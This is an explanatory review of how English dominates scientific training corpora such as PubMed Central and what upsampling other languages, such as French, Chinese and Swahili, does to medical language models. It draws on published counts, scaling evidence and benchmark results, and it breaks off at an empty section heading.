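# English dominance in scientific training text and the effects of upsampling other languages

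## Scientific archives, pre-training and upsampling

Upsampling means showing a language model some texts more often during training than their share of the corpus would give. Developers use it when they want a model to do well at something the corpus mostly lacks. Medical models for speakers of French or Chinese, for example, learn largely from archives of scientific papers. Many of them train on PubMed Central, where about 98% of the articles in the open part are in English. A developer who wants better French can repeat the few French papers many times. This may improve the model's French, but it also takes up training that could have gone to other text.

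### From a general model to a medical one

A language model is a program that, given a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is the unit of text the model reads, usually a word or part of a word. For example, "the" is one token, while the name of a drug may take four or five. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts each token in a very large corpus from the ones before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the true next token. Nobody needs to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. Pre-training the leading general-purpose models takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026).

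The prediction error is called the loss. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 3.0 if it was one in twenty. Training reduces the average loss over the training text, but a model can also achieve a low average by memorising, which is a risk when the same page is repeated many times. Developers therefore keep some text out of training and measure the average loss on it, called the validation loss, where lower is better. Researchers who work with several languages compute a validation loss for each. They can compare the French validation loss of two models if both models split text into tokens in the same way. Comparing a French loss with an English one is harder because a French token may hold less text than an English one.

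Validation loss is easy to measure, but it is not enough to judge how useful a model is. In *CardioLM*, Danu, Rodríguez-Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave small models in seven languages extra training on medical and cardiology text. The training cut one measure of prediction error by up to a factor of eight, but the models' scores at marking diseases, symptoms, procedures and drugs in case reports changed by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because a lower loss may not mean better results on exam questions and other practical tests, good studies report both.

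Pre-training from scratch is too expensive for most medical teams, so they usually take an existing general model and continue the same kind of training on medical text. This is called continual pre-training. For example, in *Biomed-Enriched*, Touchent, Godey and de la Clergerie (2025) trained OLMo2-7B, an open general-purpose model with seven billion parameters, on a further 33.6 billion tokens from PubMed Central. This took 68 hours on 128 chips. The result is a specialist model, meaning one trained, or trained further, on text from a single field.

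Other papers call continual pre-training "continued" or "domain-adaptive" pre-training. Fine-tuning usually means a shorter, later round of training on examples of a task, such as questions with their answers, but usage varies. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (DatologyAI Team, 2026) uses the word for training on plain chemistry text, which amounts to continual pre-training.

Continual pre-training can make a model worse at things it did well before, because its parameters shift to fit the new text. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual precaution is to mix in some of the older, general text. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a simple method that often works.

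### What an archive of whole papers offers

A full-text archive holds complete scientific papers, not just their abstracts. PubMed Central, an archive run by the US National Library of Medicine, opened in 2000 with two journals and held 11.8 million articles on medicine and the life sciences by mid-2026.

Such text attracts model builders partly because each page contains so much knowledge. Touchent and colleagues used a large language model to grade 400,000 paragraphs from the archive from 1 to 5 for usefulness in college teaching, then trained a small model to grade the rest. The median grade was 4, and 87% of paragraphs from review articles received a 4. FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, was built earlier by grading general web text in a similar way and discarding everything below 3, which removed 92% of it. The gap is wide, although the two scales are not identical and both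 measure teaching value as judged by a model, not the number of facts.

Licences also limit which articles can be used for training. PubMed Central is free to read, but most of its content is under some form of copyright, and the library forbids bulk downloading outside its own services. Model builders therefore use the PubMed Central Open Access Subset, which contains articles under Creative Commons or similar terms. Touchent and colleagues counted about 4.5 million of them. PubMed Central's *PMC Article Datasets* page sorts them into articles that permit commercial use, articles that do not, and articles with unclear or custom terms. In *BioMistral*, Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024) took only the articles that permit commercial use when they built their medical model, so that companies could use its output too.

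The third advantage is clean structure. According to PubMed Central's *About PMC* page, the library converts every article to one standard file format that marks up the parts of the document, so a program can separate the running text from tables and reference lists. Touchent and colleagues used this markup to split the open subset into 133 million paragraphs. The format also flags the collection's retracted papers, which a careful developer may want to drop. Some of the older articles, which go back to the eighteenth century, are less tidy because they come from scanned pages.

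It is also useful to label language by paragraph, because an English article may contain a French passage that a developer will miss when sorting whole articles by their main language. Touchent and colleagues therefore had their grading model label the language of each paragraph.

### Upsampling in a corpus of a hundred pages

When the training budget is fixed, showing a model more text in one language means showing it less in others. Suppose a corpus has 99 English pages and one French page, and the budget allows the model to read 100 pages. Under the natural distribution, in which each language gets the share it has in the corpus, the model reads every page once. If the developer shows the French page ten times instead, only 90 readings remain for English, and nine English pages go unread.

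| | English pages read | Readings of the French page | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural distribution | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Upsampling, same budget | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Upsampling, larger budget | 99 | 10 | 109 |
| Loss weighting | 99 | 1, with its error counted ten times | 100 |

Adding French by training for longer may suit a developer with spare computing power, but researchers then can't tell whether the French or the longer training improved the model. Touchent and colleagues avoided this problem by training every version of their model on the same number of tokens. They trained one version on the archive as it is and another with every article containing French repeated ten times, which also repeated any English in those articles.

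The last row of the table shows loss weighting, the main alternative to upsampling. The developer leaves the sampling unchanged and multiplies the training error on the French page, so that one reading of it changes the parameters more. Every English page stays in the sample, but English's share of the total error that training reduces falls from 99% to about 91%.

Upsampling a rarer language by the same factor displaces less English. Going from one reading to ten of a language with 1% of the corpus takes up another 9% of the training budget, while for a language with 0.1% it takes up only another 0.9%. But repeating a page of French adds no new words or facts, and at some point the model is memorising the page instead of getting better at French.

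When a corpus has dozens of languages, developers often set a single number, the sampling temperature, instead of choosing how many times to repeat each language's text. A temperature of 1 keeps the natural distribution, and higher values make the shares more even by sampling languages with less text more often. At a very high temperature, the model would train on the toy corpus's one French page about fifty times.

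Developers can also change the mix by cutting back the dominant language. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a multilingual model whose developers sampled English and computer code at half their natural rate. Developers who can't train on a whole archive can instead select the rare languages first. Labrak and colleagues had room for only three billion tokens of PubMed Central, so they prioritized papers in languages other than English and filled the rest with English. This raises the share of the other languages without necessarily repeating any text.

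### French and Chinese as minority languages

In everyday use, a minority language is one such as Basque or Occitan, and the Salamandra report uses the term that way. In work on training data, it is more useful to define a minority language as one with little text in a given collection, however many people speak it. French and Chinese are both minority languages in PubMed Central by this definition. *Language corpora for the Dutch medical domain* (2026) counts Dutch among the minority languages, which makes sense for medical text, though not for the Netherlands. Danu and colleagues make the same point about clinical records, which can be scarce even in languages with plenty of general text.

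A language can count as well supplied in one dataset but not in another. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) takes four languages from mC4, a large corpus of web pages, and treats only English as well supplied. The corpus has 2,733 billion tokens of English and 39 billion of Chinese, a ratio of seventy to one. The paper does treat Chinese as well supplied in its translation experiments, where the training data has 55 million pairs of matching sentences for English and Chinese and 600,000 for English and Romanian.

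### Two questions for the evidence

A developer deciding whether to upsample a language needs to know whether it improves performance in that language and how much, if at all, it reduces performance in English, other languages or other subjects. These questions are easy to conflate, but they require different measurements. A study that tests a model only in French does not show whether upsampling French reduced performance elsewhere.

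The best evidence of how upsampling affects the target language comes from comparing two models with the same starting point and training budget that differ only in how often that language appeared in their training data. If the language is French, researchers can compare validation loss on unseen French papers or scores on French medical questions. Touchent and colleagues used FrenchMedMCQA, a set of French multiple-choice questions on medicine.

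Training on English papers may by itself improve a model's answers in French, an effect called cross-lingual transfer, since much medical knowledge is the same in both languages. If researchers compare the upsampled model only with the general model they started from, they will attribute to the repeated French text gains that the English papers may have produced. They also need to compare it with a model that had the same amount of medical training under the natural distribution of languages.

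Test results can also be misleading. Exams written in the target language are scarce, so Labrak and colleagues had GPT-3.5 translate English ones into seven languages. This gives wide coverage, but a model's wrong answer may reflect a bad translation.

To measure the harm from upsampling, researchers have to test everything that the developer did not upsample: English validation loss, English medical exams, questions in third languages, and subjects outside medicine. English scores can fall for two reasons. The model may have been trained on less English, as with the nine missing pages in the toy corpus, which is displacement. Or the French training may have directly made the model worse at English, which is interference. To tell them apart, researchers would need to train another model on only the 90 English pages. If it did as well in English as the upsampled model, displacement would explain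 the whole drop. Interference has a wider form, the curse of multilinguality, in which a model of fixed size does worse in each language as developers add more languages.

Continual pre-training can also cause forgetting, whatever the language mix. *EvoLM* (2025) reports general-task results for a series of models with increasing amounts of continual pre-training. Experiments of this kind show how much a specialist model would have lost without upsampling, so that this loss is not wrongly attributed to upsampling.

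Few researchers have run such comparisons on scientific archives, so some of the evidence has to be indirect. The theory of sampling explains how repetition changes the course of training, which is relevant to both questions. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs, relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of text. Scaling laws for repeated text mainly help answer the first question, since they estimate how soon further repeats stop helping, while those for added languages mainly help answer the second.

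Experiments on other kinds of text can measure how upsampling affects performance on both the upsampled text and general text. The DatologyAI Team, for example, fixed a budget of 200 billion tokens and gave up to 5% of it to a specialist collection of about 300 million tokens, so the model trained on that collection up to about 33 times. They tracked the loss on unseen specialist text and on general text separately. Their main collections differ from web text by subject, though, so the results may not apply to adding a second language.

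Experiments on the language mix of general web text are closer in that respect, but their results may not apply to scientific papers. French and English papers share drug names, units and formulas, which might make transfer between them easier than between ordinary web pages.

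## How much of the scientific literature is in English

Roughly 85% of recent papers in several large catalogues of scientific publishing are in English, compared with about 98% in PubMed Central's open subset. Much of the shortage of non-English text that developers try to fix by upsampling arises after publication, because archives and training sets include only some papers.

### Counts of published papers

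Pradier, Céspedes and Larivière (2025) compiled the longest series in *A smack of all neighbouring languages*, which covers 87.6 million journal articles and conference papers from 1990 to 2023. English fell from 93.9% of the total in 1990 to 85.5% in 2023. They took the papers from Dimensions, a bibliographic database, and each paper's language from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly works. They matched the two by DOI, the permanent code that most publishers attach to papers.

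English's share of papers fell even though the number of English papers rose from about 880,000 a year to almost 5 million, because the number in all other languages combined rose faster, from about 57,000 to 845,000. Only Indonesian, Portuguese and Spanish each grew faster than English. Indonesian went from almost nothing to 2.7% of papers, which Pradier and colleagues link to a 2014 government decree on open publication and the spread of free software for running journals. French, the second most common language of science in 1990, had fallen to about 1% of papers by 2023. Part of the decline in English's share comes from the databases now covering more journals in other languages.

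*Since the Scientific Literature Is Multilingual, Our Models Should Be Too* (Ebrahimi and Church, 2024) reports almost the same figure for abstracts. Ebrahimi and Church drew three samples of about 30 million abstracts each from a June 2023 snapshot of Semantic Scholar, a search engine for scientific papers. They ran two language detectors on every abstract and kept only those for which both identified the same language with high confidence. This left an average of 28.6 million abstracts per sample, of which 85.11% were in English. The rest were in 50 other languages. French, Spanish, Chinese, Portuguese and Indonesian together made up 10.4% of the total, and the other 45 made up less than 5%, or about 1.3 million abstracts.

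A third count covers works from 2020 with DOIs from Crossref, the main DOI registration agency for scholarly publishers. *Research Assessment Systems and the Effects of Publication Language* (Snijder and Kingsley) reports that German came second with 2.9%, ahead of Portuguese, Spanish and Indonesian. *Evaluating Multilingual Metadata Quality in Crossref* (Donathan, Nason and colleagues, 2026) found that the vast majority of a random sample of 519,665 article records were still in English only.

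The share of English also depends on how selective a catalogue is. In *Evaluating the linguistic coverage of OpenAlex*, Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues compared OpenAlex with Web of Science, a commercial database that includes only journals that meet its criteria. They also checked a sample of OpenAlex's language labels by hand and corrected its totals for the errors they found.

| Catalogue | Counted or reported by | Coverage | Share in English |
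|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | Céspedes and colleagues | Articles, 2000–2020 | 96.4% |
| Dimensions | Pradier and colleagues | Articles and conference papers, 2023 | 85.5% |
| Crossref | Snijder and Kingsley | Works from 2020 | Over 85% |
| Semantic Scholar | Ebrahimi and Church | Abstracts, as of June 2023 | 85.1% |
| OpenAlex, original labels | Céspedes and colleagues | Articles, 2000–2020 | 75% |
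| OpenAlex, corrected labels | Céspedes and colleagues | Articles, 2000–2020 | 68% |

The three figures near 85% are not fully independent. Dimensions relies heavily on Crossref's records, so both mostly cover papers with a Crossref DOI. OpenAlex, which supplied the language labels for the Dimensions count, also uses one of the two language detectors that Ebrahimi and Church ran.

All three figures probably overstate the share of papers in English. According to a survey that Pradier and colleagues cite, 54% of the Latin American journals in the Directory of Open Access Journals have no permanent identifiers. Many Asian journals get their DOIs from agencies other than Crossref, so they are less likely to appear in either database. OpenAlex has broader coverage, but its 68% includes documents other than research papers. About a fifth of the documents that Céspedes and colleagues checked were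 not research articles or had not appeared in academic journals. The true share for research papers is probably below 85%, but it is hard to say by how much.

### Why PubMed Central is more English than the literature

Touchent and colleagues' estimate that 98% is in English implies that about 90,000 of the open subset's 4.5 million articles are in other languages. Labrak and colleagues give a slightly higher figure, 98.75%, with nine other languages making up the rest.

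It isn't clear whether the 98.75% figure describes the articles in PubMed Central that permit commercial use or the 1.47 million documents that Labrak and colleagues selected for training. If it describes the selected documents, the pool they came from was probably even more English, because the selection favoured other languages. The difference between 98% and 98.75% matters a good deal to a developer who wants to upsample other languages, because a 2% non-English share of an archive contains 60% more text than a 1.25% share.

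The amount of scientific text in a single language other than English can be tiny. *Biomedical and Clinical Language Models for Spanish* (2021) describes a 2017 crawl of open-access articles from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of medical papers. The crawl produced only 892 Spanish documents, containing about 1.9 million words. *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists a French medical corpus of 671 million words, of which 1.4 million came from PubMed and most came from patents.

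PubMed Central has a higher share of English than the literature as a whole partly because it holds little work from the social sciences and humanities, where Pradier and colleagues found the lowest share of English. But even in medicine and the life sciences, slightly more than 20% of journals publish mainly in another language or in a mix of languages.

Many of those journals are missing from the sources that large archives draw on. Scopus, Web of Science's main commercial rival, requires English titles and abstracts from journals in other languages, and Web of Science has a similar rule. Snijder and Kingsley cite a 2022 count of more than 25,000 journals that use Open Journal Systems, a free publishing program popular with universities and small publishers. Only 1.2% were in Web of Science and 5.7% in Scopus.

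The Directory of Open Access Journals is less restrictive. By 2023 it listed more than 20,000 journals, almost half of which were in neither Scopus nor Web of Science. *How Balanced Is Multilingualism in Scholarly Journals?* analyses the 17,564 journals it listed in April 2022. After English, the most common languages were Spanish (1,650 journals), Portuguese (1,052) and Indonesian (833). French had 292.

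Scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health, who write mostly in English, must deposit their papers in PubMed Central. The archive's standard file format favours publishers that can supply structured files, so a small journal that produces only PDFs must do more work before it can take part.

Licences narrow the collection again. *The Word and the Way* (2026) points out that the open subset leaves out most of the articles that subscription journals deposit in PubMed Central. It is less clear that this favours English. Journals in the Directory of Open Access Journals are free to read whatever their language, so for many Spanish or Indonesian journals the obstacle may be getting into PubMed Central at all. The licence may matter more for French medical journals that charge for subscriptions.

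French archives hold many biomedical documents that PubMed Central lacks. *CamemBERT-bio* (2023), a paper on a French medical model, reports 108,183 French documents from biology and medical journals since 1990 in ISTEX, a database of 27 million scientific publications. PubMed Central's open subset has only about 90,000 articles in all languages other than English combined.

HAL, the French national archive where researchers deposit their own work, has a very different mix of languages from PubMed Central. *HALvest-Contrastive* (2024) describes HALvest, a corpus of more than 778,000 HAL documents in 56 languages. English accounts for about 60% of the documents but only 47% of the 17.4 billion tokens. Non-English documents average about 29,000 tokens, compared with 18,000 for English ones. This may be partly because they include more theses and books, and partly because many models split French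 words into more tokens than English words. Developers need to know whether a language share refers to documents or tokens, because training budgets are measured in tokens.

### English-only filters in training sets

People who turn a catalogue of papers into training data may remove those that aren't in English. Lo, Wang and colleagues (2019) did this when they built S2ORC, a corpus of 81.1 million papers, from the Semantic Scholar collection. They first discarded records with no title, no authors or hardly any text, then ran a language detector and removed every paper that scored below 0.9 for English.

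The language filter removed 15.2 million papers, about 16% of those that had passed the earlier checks. This is close to the 15% of Semantic Scholar abstracts that Ebrahimi and Church later found were in languages other than English, although the filter must also have removed some English papers with odd text. Lo and colleagues limited the corpus to English because this reduced errors from GROBID, the program they used to convert PDFs into structured text.

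*peS2o (Pretraining Efficiently on S2ORC) Dataset* (Soldaini and Lo, 2023) describes a later version of the corpus with a stricter filter. It contains about 39 million papers and abstracts prepared for pre-training language models. Soldaini and Lo detected the language of each paragraph in the full papers and kept a paper only if English was the most common. They also removed any section whose words were very improbable according to a list of English word frequencies. This helps remove garbled text, but it would probably also remove a French or Spanish section from an English paper.

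*Dolma* (2024) is an open corpus of three trillion tokens, mostly from web pages but also from books, encyclopaedias and scientific papers. The papers come from peS2o without further changes, so peS2o's English filter also affects general models trained on Dolma. Adding French web pages to the mix would not restore the French papers that the filter removed.

Quality filters can have a similar effect even when they don't select by language. According to Touchent and colleagues, the developers of Meditron, a medical model, scored articles partly on citation counts and journal reputation, then gave higher-scoring articles more weight. Pradier and colleagues found that 98.9% of the references in their data were to works in English. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because databases record references more often for English papers. Still, a developer who favours highly cited papers is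 likely to end up with more English text.

Other training sets keep a wider range of languages. *Common Corpus* (2025), a large collection of openly usable text, labels each document with an automatically detected language and lists the 50 largest languages by documents, words and tokens. *Africa-Papers* (2026), an academic corpus of about 10 billion tokens, takes papers in French, Arabic and Portuguese from OpenAlex and the Directory of Open Access Journals.

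PDFs, the only format many small journals offer, are another large source of text. Hugging Face built *FinePDFs* (2025) from the PDFs in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, after nearly exhausting the archive's ordinary web pages. According to the PDF Association, an industry body, the corpus has about 3 trillion tokens in 1,733 languages. It mixes scientific papers with every other kind of PDF, so its language shares are weak evidence of how much scientific writing is in each language.

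### How language labels go wrong

Almost all of these counts depend on language-detection software. A typical detector compares the frequencies of short runs of letters with those in text whose language is known. For example, "sch" is common in German and "ção" in Portuguese. The detector returns the most likely language and a probability. Researchers usually set a minimum probability and discard text that falls below it, which makes the remaining labels more reliable but can change the mix of languages.

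Language detectors do worse on short texts, especially those full of technical terms. In *Citing Foreign Language Sources*, Bertin and Atanassova (2023) ran a detector on paper titles from S2ORC to see what the dataset's English filter had missed. Of the 5.9 million papers with a confident label, the detector classified 0.6% as non-English, mostly as Latin, probably because medical titles contain so many Latin names. They also checked 100 titles for each language by hand and excluded more than 40 languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Vietnamese, because fewer than half the labels were right.

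*The Pile* (2021), an early open pre-training corpus that includes PubMed Central, is 97.4% English by its developers' rough estimate. They warned against drawing conclusions from this figure about languages with little text, which are the languages a developer is most likely to want to upsample.

OpenAlex also mislabels papers because it detects their language from the abstract, or from the title if there is no abstract, rather than from the full text. Most papers in other languages also have an English title and abstract, so a paper written in Chinese can easily be labeled as English. For a study by Céspedes and colleagues, 14 people looked up 6,836 articles and were able to establish the language of the full text for 5,747. The study estimated that 14.7% of OpenAlex's language labels were wrong.

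Céspedes and colleagues estimated that OpenAlex labels about 5.5 million Chinese, 4 million Russian and 3.6 million Korean papers as English. Correcting the labels almost tripled the number of Russian papers and almost doubled the number of Chinese ones. The counts for French and German fell, because OpenAlex had labeled more English papers as French or German than French or German papers as English.

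The detector's 55 languages do not include Serbian, although several papers in the sample were in Serbian. *New Textual Corpora for Serbian Language Modeling* (2024) describes a corpus of more than 560 million words built from doctoral theses alone, so academic writing in Serbian is not scarce.

These errors affect which papers are repeated in upsampling. Only about three-quarters of the papers that OpenAlex labels as French are in French, so a developer who used the labels to repeat French papers ten times would also repeat many English ones. For Chinese, the larger problem is papers that should have the label but don't. Only 64% of the papers labeled as Chinese are in Chinese, and the corrected total is almost twice the number labeled, which implies that only about a third of OpenAlex's Chinese-language papers are labeled as Chinese.

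### Foreign-language passages inside English papers

A correctly labeled article can still contain passages in another language, such as a French abstract above an English paper in a Canadian journal, or a Spanish questionnaire in a study of patients in Mexico. Journal software can also list such a paper under only one language. Open Journal Systems registers a paper's DOI under the main language of the submission, according to a guide from its developer, the Public Knowledge Project.

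Counting text by article label can miss much of a rare language. Suppose an archive has 1,000 articles of 5,000 words each, and four of them are labeled French. Counting by label would give 20,000 words of French. If 40 of the English articles also have a French abstract of 250 words, the archive contains another 10,000 words of French, so the count omits a third of the total. The same abstracts would barely change the count of English.

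Conversely, *CamemBERT-bio* reports that some of its French documents contained English passages, and that the amount of English this added to the corpus is unknown.

Labelling each paragraph separately, as Touchent and colleagues did for PubMed Central, avoids much of this problem, but gives the detector less text to work with than a whole article would. Touchent and colleagues also discarded paragraphs of fewer than 64 tokens, so short passages such as translated titles and keyword lists would still be left out.

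## How models trained on English science handle other languages

Models trained mostly on English science usually do worse in other languages, but the size of the gap varies greatly. An early model for scientific papers could hardly process Chinese, while leading commercial models from 2026 answer medical questions about as well in Spanish as in English. Tests on finished models measure this gap but seldom show what causes it, because the models differ in size, age and general training as well as in the language of their scientific training text.

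### A vocabulary without Chinese

SciBERT, released in 2019, was trained on papers from Semantic Scholar, mostly in biomedicine and computer science. It is an encoder, a model that turns text into a vector (a list of numbers) that search engines can compare with others to find papers on similar subjects. Ebrahimi and Church found that when SciBERT split the Chinese abstracts in their Semantic Scholar data into tokens, about 93% of the tokens were "unknown". For XLM-R, a general encoder trained on text in 100 languages, the figure was 0.06%.

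SciBERT loses the information in most Chinese characters before it starts processing the text. A model can only use tokens from its vocabulary, a fixed list that its developers draw up before training, and SciBERT's list came from English papers. SciBERT can still handle a French word that isn't on the list by breaking it into shorter pieces, down to single letters if necessary. Only 0.08% of tokens in French abstracts are unknown, the same as in English ones. But most Chinese characters aren't on the list and can't be broken into pieces that are, so SciBERT replaces each of them with the same placeholder.

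The model then looks up a vector for each token. Every placeholder gets the same vector, so the model can't distinguish the Chinese words for "liver" and "lung". In an abstract of 200 tokens, only about 14 would still carry any meaning, and these are often numbers or names in Latin letters. An English translation at the end of the abstract may not help, because the placeholders can fill the model's maximum input length before the English begins.

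Upsampling Chinese papers can't help SciBERT until its vocabulary changes, because the model would still receive the text as rows of placeholders for unknown tokens. The same applies, to varying degrees, to Korean, Japanese, Arabic and Hindi. Ebrahimi and Church found 14 languages in which more than 60% of tokens were unknown, with 973,000 abstracts between them.

Multilingual vocabularies have largely removed the problem of unknown tokens. XLM-R's worst result was 3%, in Malayalam. Many current models can also break any character into bytes, which leaves no unknown tokens, but some languages then need many more tokens than English for the same sentence.

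### Perplexity, citations and false summaries

Ebrahimi and Church measured pseudo-perplexity in languages that SciBERT can process. They hid one token of an abstract at a time and recorded the probability the model assigned to the correct token. A score of 5 means the hidden token was roughly as hard to predict as a choice among five equally likely tokens. One version of SciBERT scored 5.1 in English, 6.3 in Spanish and 7.9 in French, but 29 in Indonesian, 62 in Czech and 148 in Hungarian. XLM-R scored between 3 and 7 in all 26 languages.

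As with validation loss, small differences between languages don't mean much. When a model splits a foreign word into several fragments, it can often predict one fragment from the others. This may be why a second version of SciBERT, which ignores capital letters, scored slightly better in Portuguese than in English.

Another test compares a paper's vector with the combined vector of its references, which should be close because papers usually cite work on their own subject. Ebrahimi and Church ran this test on Specter, a version of SciBERT trained on citation links, and found that non-English papers matched their references clearly less well than English papers did. The difference was small for ProNE, which builds vectors from the citation network alone. This suggests that the problem lies in how Specter processes the papers, not in what they cite. Two later encoders, SciNCL and Specter2,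 did better than Specter but not as well as ProNE. Almost all recorded references are to works in English, so the test probably mainly measures whether an encoder places a non-English paper near English papers on the same subject.

Semantic Scholar showed readers one-sentence summaries written by a model that worked only in English. In November 2023, a Japanese paper about ants and aphids in a citrus orchard had a summary about a five-year-old boy with encephalitis, and a Persian paper about engineering plates had one about the Paris attacks. Summaries of French and Spanish papers were more sensible, because the model mostly copied a sentence from the abstract. These examples don't show how often such errors occurred, because Ebrahimi and Church picked them by hand. They also assumed, without testing, that poor scores on their other measures lead to worse results in practical tasks such as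 recommending papers.

### What newer encoders can do

Search across languages has improved a great deal since then, but much of the progress has come from general multilingual encoders, not from ones made for science. In *MMed-Bench-IR*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) gave ten search systems the same biomedical questions in six languages and had them search 80,049 English passages for evidence. They scored each system from 0 to 1, with higher scores for ranking relevant passages near the top.

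SapBERT, an English biomedical encoder, scored 0.82 for English questions, 0.50 for French and 0.06 for Japanese. BGE-M3, a general multilingual encoder, scored 0.86, 0.82 and 0.68. Some of the questions were badly machine-translated, and only 80% of a sample of the Japanese ones passed an AI quality check. But both encoders received the same questions, so bad translations can't explain such a large difference between them. SapBERT also did very badly in Chinese and Russian, but not in Spanish. An English vocabulary would produce this pattern, though Lee and colleagues did not test that explanation.

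They also gave BGE-M3 extra training on 137,000 medical examples in several languages. This barely changed its results in the evidence search, where its Japanese score rose from 0.68 to 0.69. A good multilingual encoder seems to already handle much of the medical vocabulary this task requires. *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), which describes a system that matches claims on the web to scientific papers, also reports that multilingual encoders did better than English-focused ones across three languages.

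An encoder built mainly for English can work well in French if it is large enough. *CLIRudit* (Valentini, Kozlowski and Larivière, 2025) used English keywords to search 16,389 French abstracts from Érudit, a Canadian publishing platform. Large encoders such as NV-Embed-v2, an English search model with 7.8 billion parameters, did about as well on the French text as searches that relied on human translations. However, NV-Embed-v2 had seen some French in training, and most of the articles came from the humanities and social sciences, so the result may not hold for medicine or for languages less similar to English.

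Encoders made for scientific papers have been slower to change. *Discourse-Aware Scientific Paper Recommendation via QA-Style Summarization and Multi-Level Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that the usual training methods rarely try to make vectors consistent across languages. Researchers had no multilingual benchmark for scientific documents until 2023, when OpenMSD appeared with papers in 103 languages.

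### What further training on PubMed did to one model

Testing one model before and after it trains on English scientific text is more informative than comparing different encoders, which can't show what such text does to a model. Patra, Singhal and colleagues (2022) did this in *Beyond English-Centric Bitexts for Better Multilingual Language Representation Learning* with XY-LENT, a multilingual encoder they had developed at Microsoft. They continued its training on PubMed text, which is almost all in English.

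Patra and colleagues then used XNLI, which tests whether a model can classify one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. The model was trained on this task with English examples only, so its scores in the other 14 languages depended on cross-lingual transfer. They tested two versions of XY-LENT: version A, which had been trained to fill in hidden tokens, and version B, which had been trained to spot tokens that another model had swapped. They also repeated the experiment on version A with a lower learning rate, so that each training step changed the parameters less.

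| XNLI accuracy (%) | A, before | A, after | A, after, lower rate | B, before | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.2 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 87.9 | 87.5 |
| French | 81.5 | 73.9 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 80.5 |
| Chinese | 78.3 | 71.8 | 76.2 | 80.1 | 78.7 |
| Arabic | 77.9 | 65.1 | 72.2 | 79.5 | 74.2 |
| Hindi | 73.3 | 60.6 | 68.7 | 76.4 | 70.3 |
| Urdu | 68.0 | 57.1 | 64.4 | 71.3 | 65.1 |
| Turkish | 77.4 | 57.8 | 68.0 | 79.5 | 72.4 |
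| Swahili | 72.8 | 45.8 | 57.4 | 75.3 | 58.8 |
| Average of 15 languages | 78.4 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 80.3 | 75.6 |

Accuracy fell in every language, but English lost only about half a point. Patra and colleagues single out Hindi, Turkish, Urdu and Swahili as the worst affected, although Arabic fell about as much as Hindi in version A. Swahili fell 27 points to 45.8%, when random guessing would give about 33%. Accuracy on ChemProt, an English test of finding relations between chemicals and proteins, rose from about 82% to 86% in both versions, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the losses in other languages.

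The larger losses were mostly in languages with less text in general collections, which suggests that a model more easily forgets what it learned from fewer examples. Distance from English doesn't explain the pattern, since losses were smaller in Chinese than in French.

The experiment has no control to separate the effect of English from the effects of medical text or of further training in general. Patra and colleagues could have added one by continuing training on English news, or on medical text in several languages. The lower learning rate cut version A's average loss by more than half, so the damage also depends on how the developer trains the model. XNLI uses general sentences, so these scores may overstate or understate how much of its ability to handle medical text in Swahili the model lost.

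XY-LENT is also an encoder from 2022, far smaller than today's leading models. The result is still a good reason to test a specialist model in every language its users need. Mixing text in other languages into the further training might prevent some of the loss, but Patra and colleagues didn't try it.

### The same medical questions in nine languages

*HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on the same 600 medical questions in nine languages. Half were multiple-choice exam questions, and half asked how two medical statements relate. Two medical experts reviewed each translation. The table gives scores for six of the models, averaged over the six sets of questions.

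| Accuracy (%) | English | Spanish | Chinese | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84 | 84 | 82 | 83 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86 | 86 | 83 | 82 | 73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71 | 70 | 65 | 61 | 50 |
| MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Gemma 3 | 77 | 73 | 64 | 61 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77 | 75 | 71 | 45 | 26 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a medical version of Qwen2.5 | 81 | 81 | 76 | 57 | 44 |

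Averaged across all 14 models, scores in German, Spanish and Portuguese were 2 to 4 points below English. The gap was about 6 points in Japanese, Chinese and Thai, 15 in Swahili and 29 in Zulu. Qwen2.5 scored 26% in Zulu, about what random guessing would give.

Medical training had no consistent effect on the gap between languages. Chen and colleagues compared each model's average in six languages that have plenty of digital text with its average in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The gap grew from 9.7 points in Gemma 3 to 13.6 in its medical version, MedGemma, but shrank from 26.8 points in Qwen2.5 to about 19 in its medical version, HuatuoGPT-o1. HuatuoGPT-o1 was also trained to reason step by step, which may have helped it more than the medical content did.

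*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models in 12 languages and found a more favourable result for MedGemma, which improved on Gemma 3 in every language, including Zulu, and raised overall accuracy from 58.8% to 64.8%. This study is more reliable on this point because it used many more questions and ran each test five times. In the smaller study, most of MedGemma's fall in Zulu came from 75 Spanish exam questions, on which it scored 15%, worse than guessing.

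Yang and colleagues found that other medical models did worse than the general models they came from. These included OpenBioLLM at two sizes and several others, some of which lost more than 20% in accuracy. The developers used different training data and methods, so the comparison doesn't show whether English medical text caused the drop.

Multiple-choice scores can miss problems with medical terminology that show up in written answers. Chen and colleagues had ten models answer 400 open questions in each language and used GPT-5.5 to grade the answers. It flagged terminology problems in 50% of the Swahili answers and 64% of the Zulu ones. Training on more medical text in those languages might help. These percentages are uncertain, though, because the researchers checked the grader against human experts only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. It agreed closely with the experts in Thai but graded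 Japanese answers much too harshly.

### How far the gap has closed

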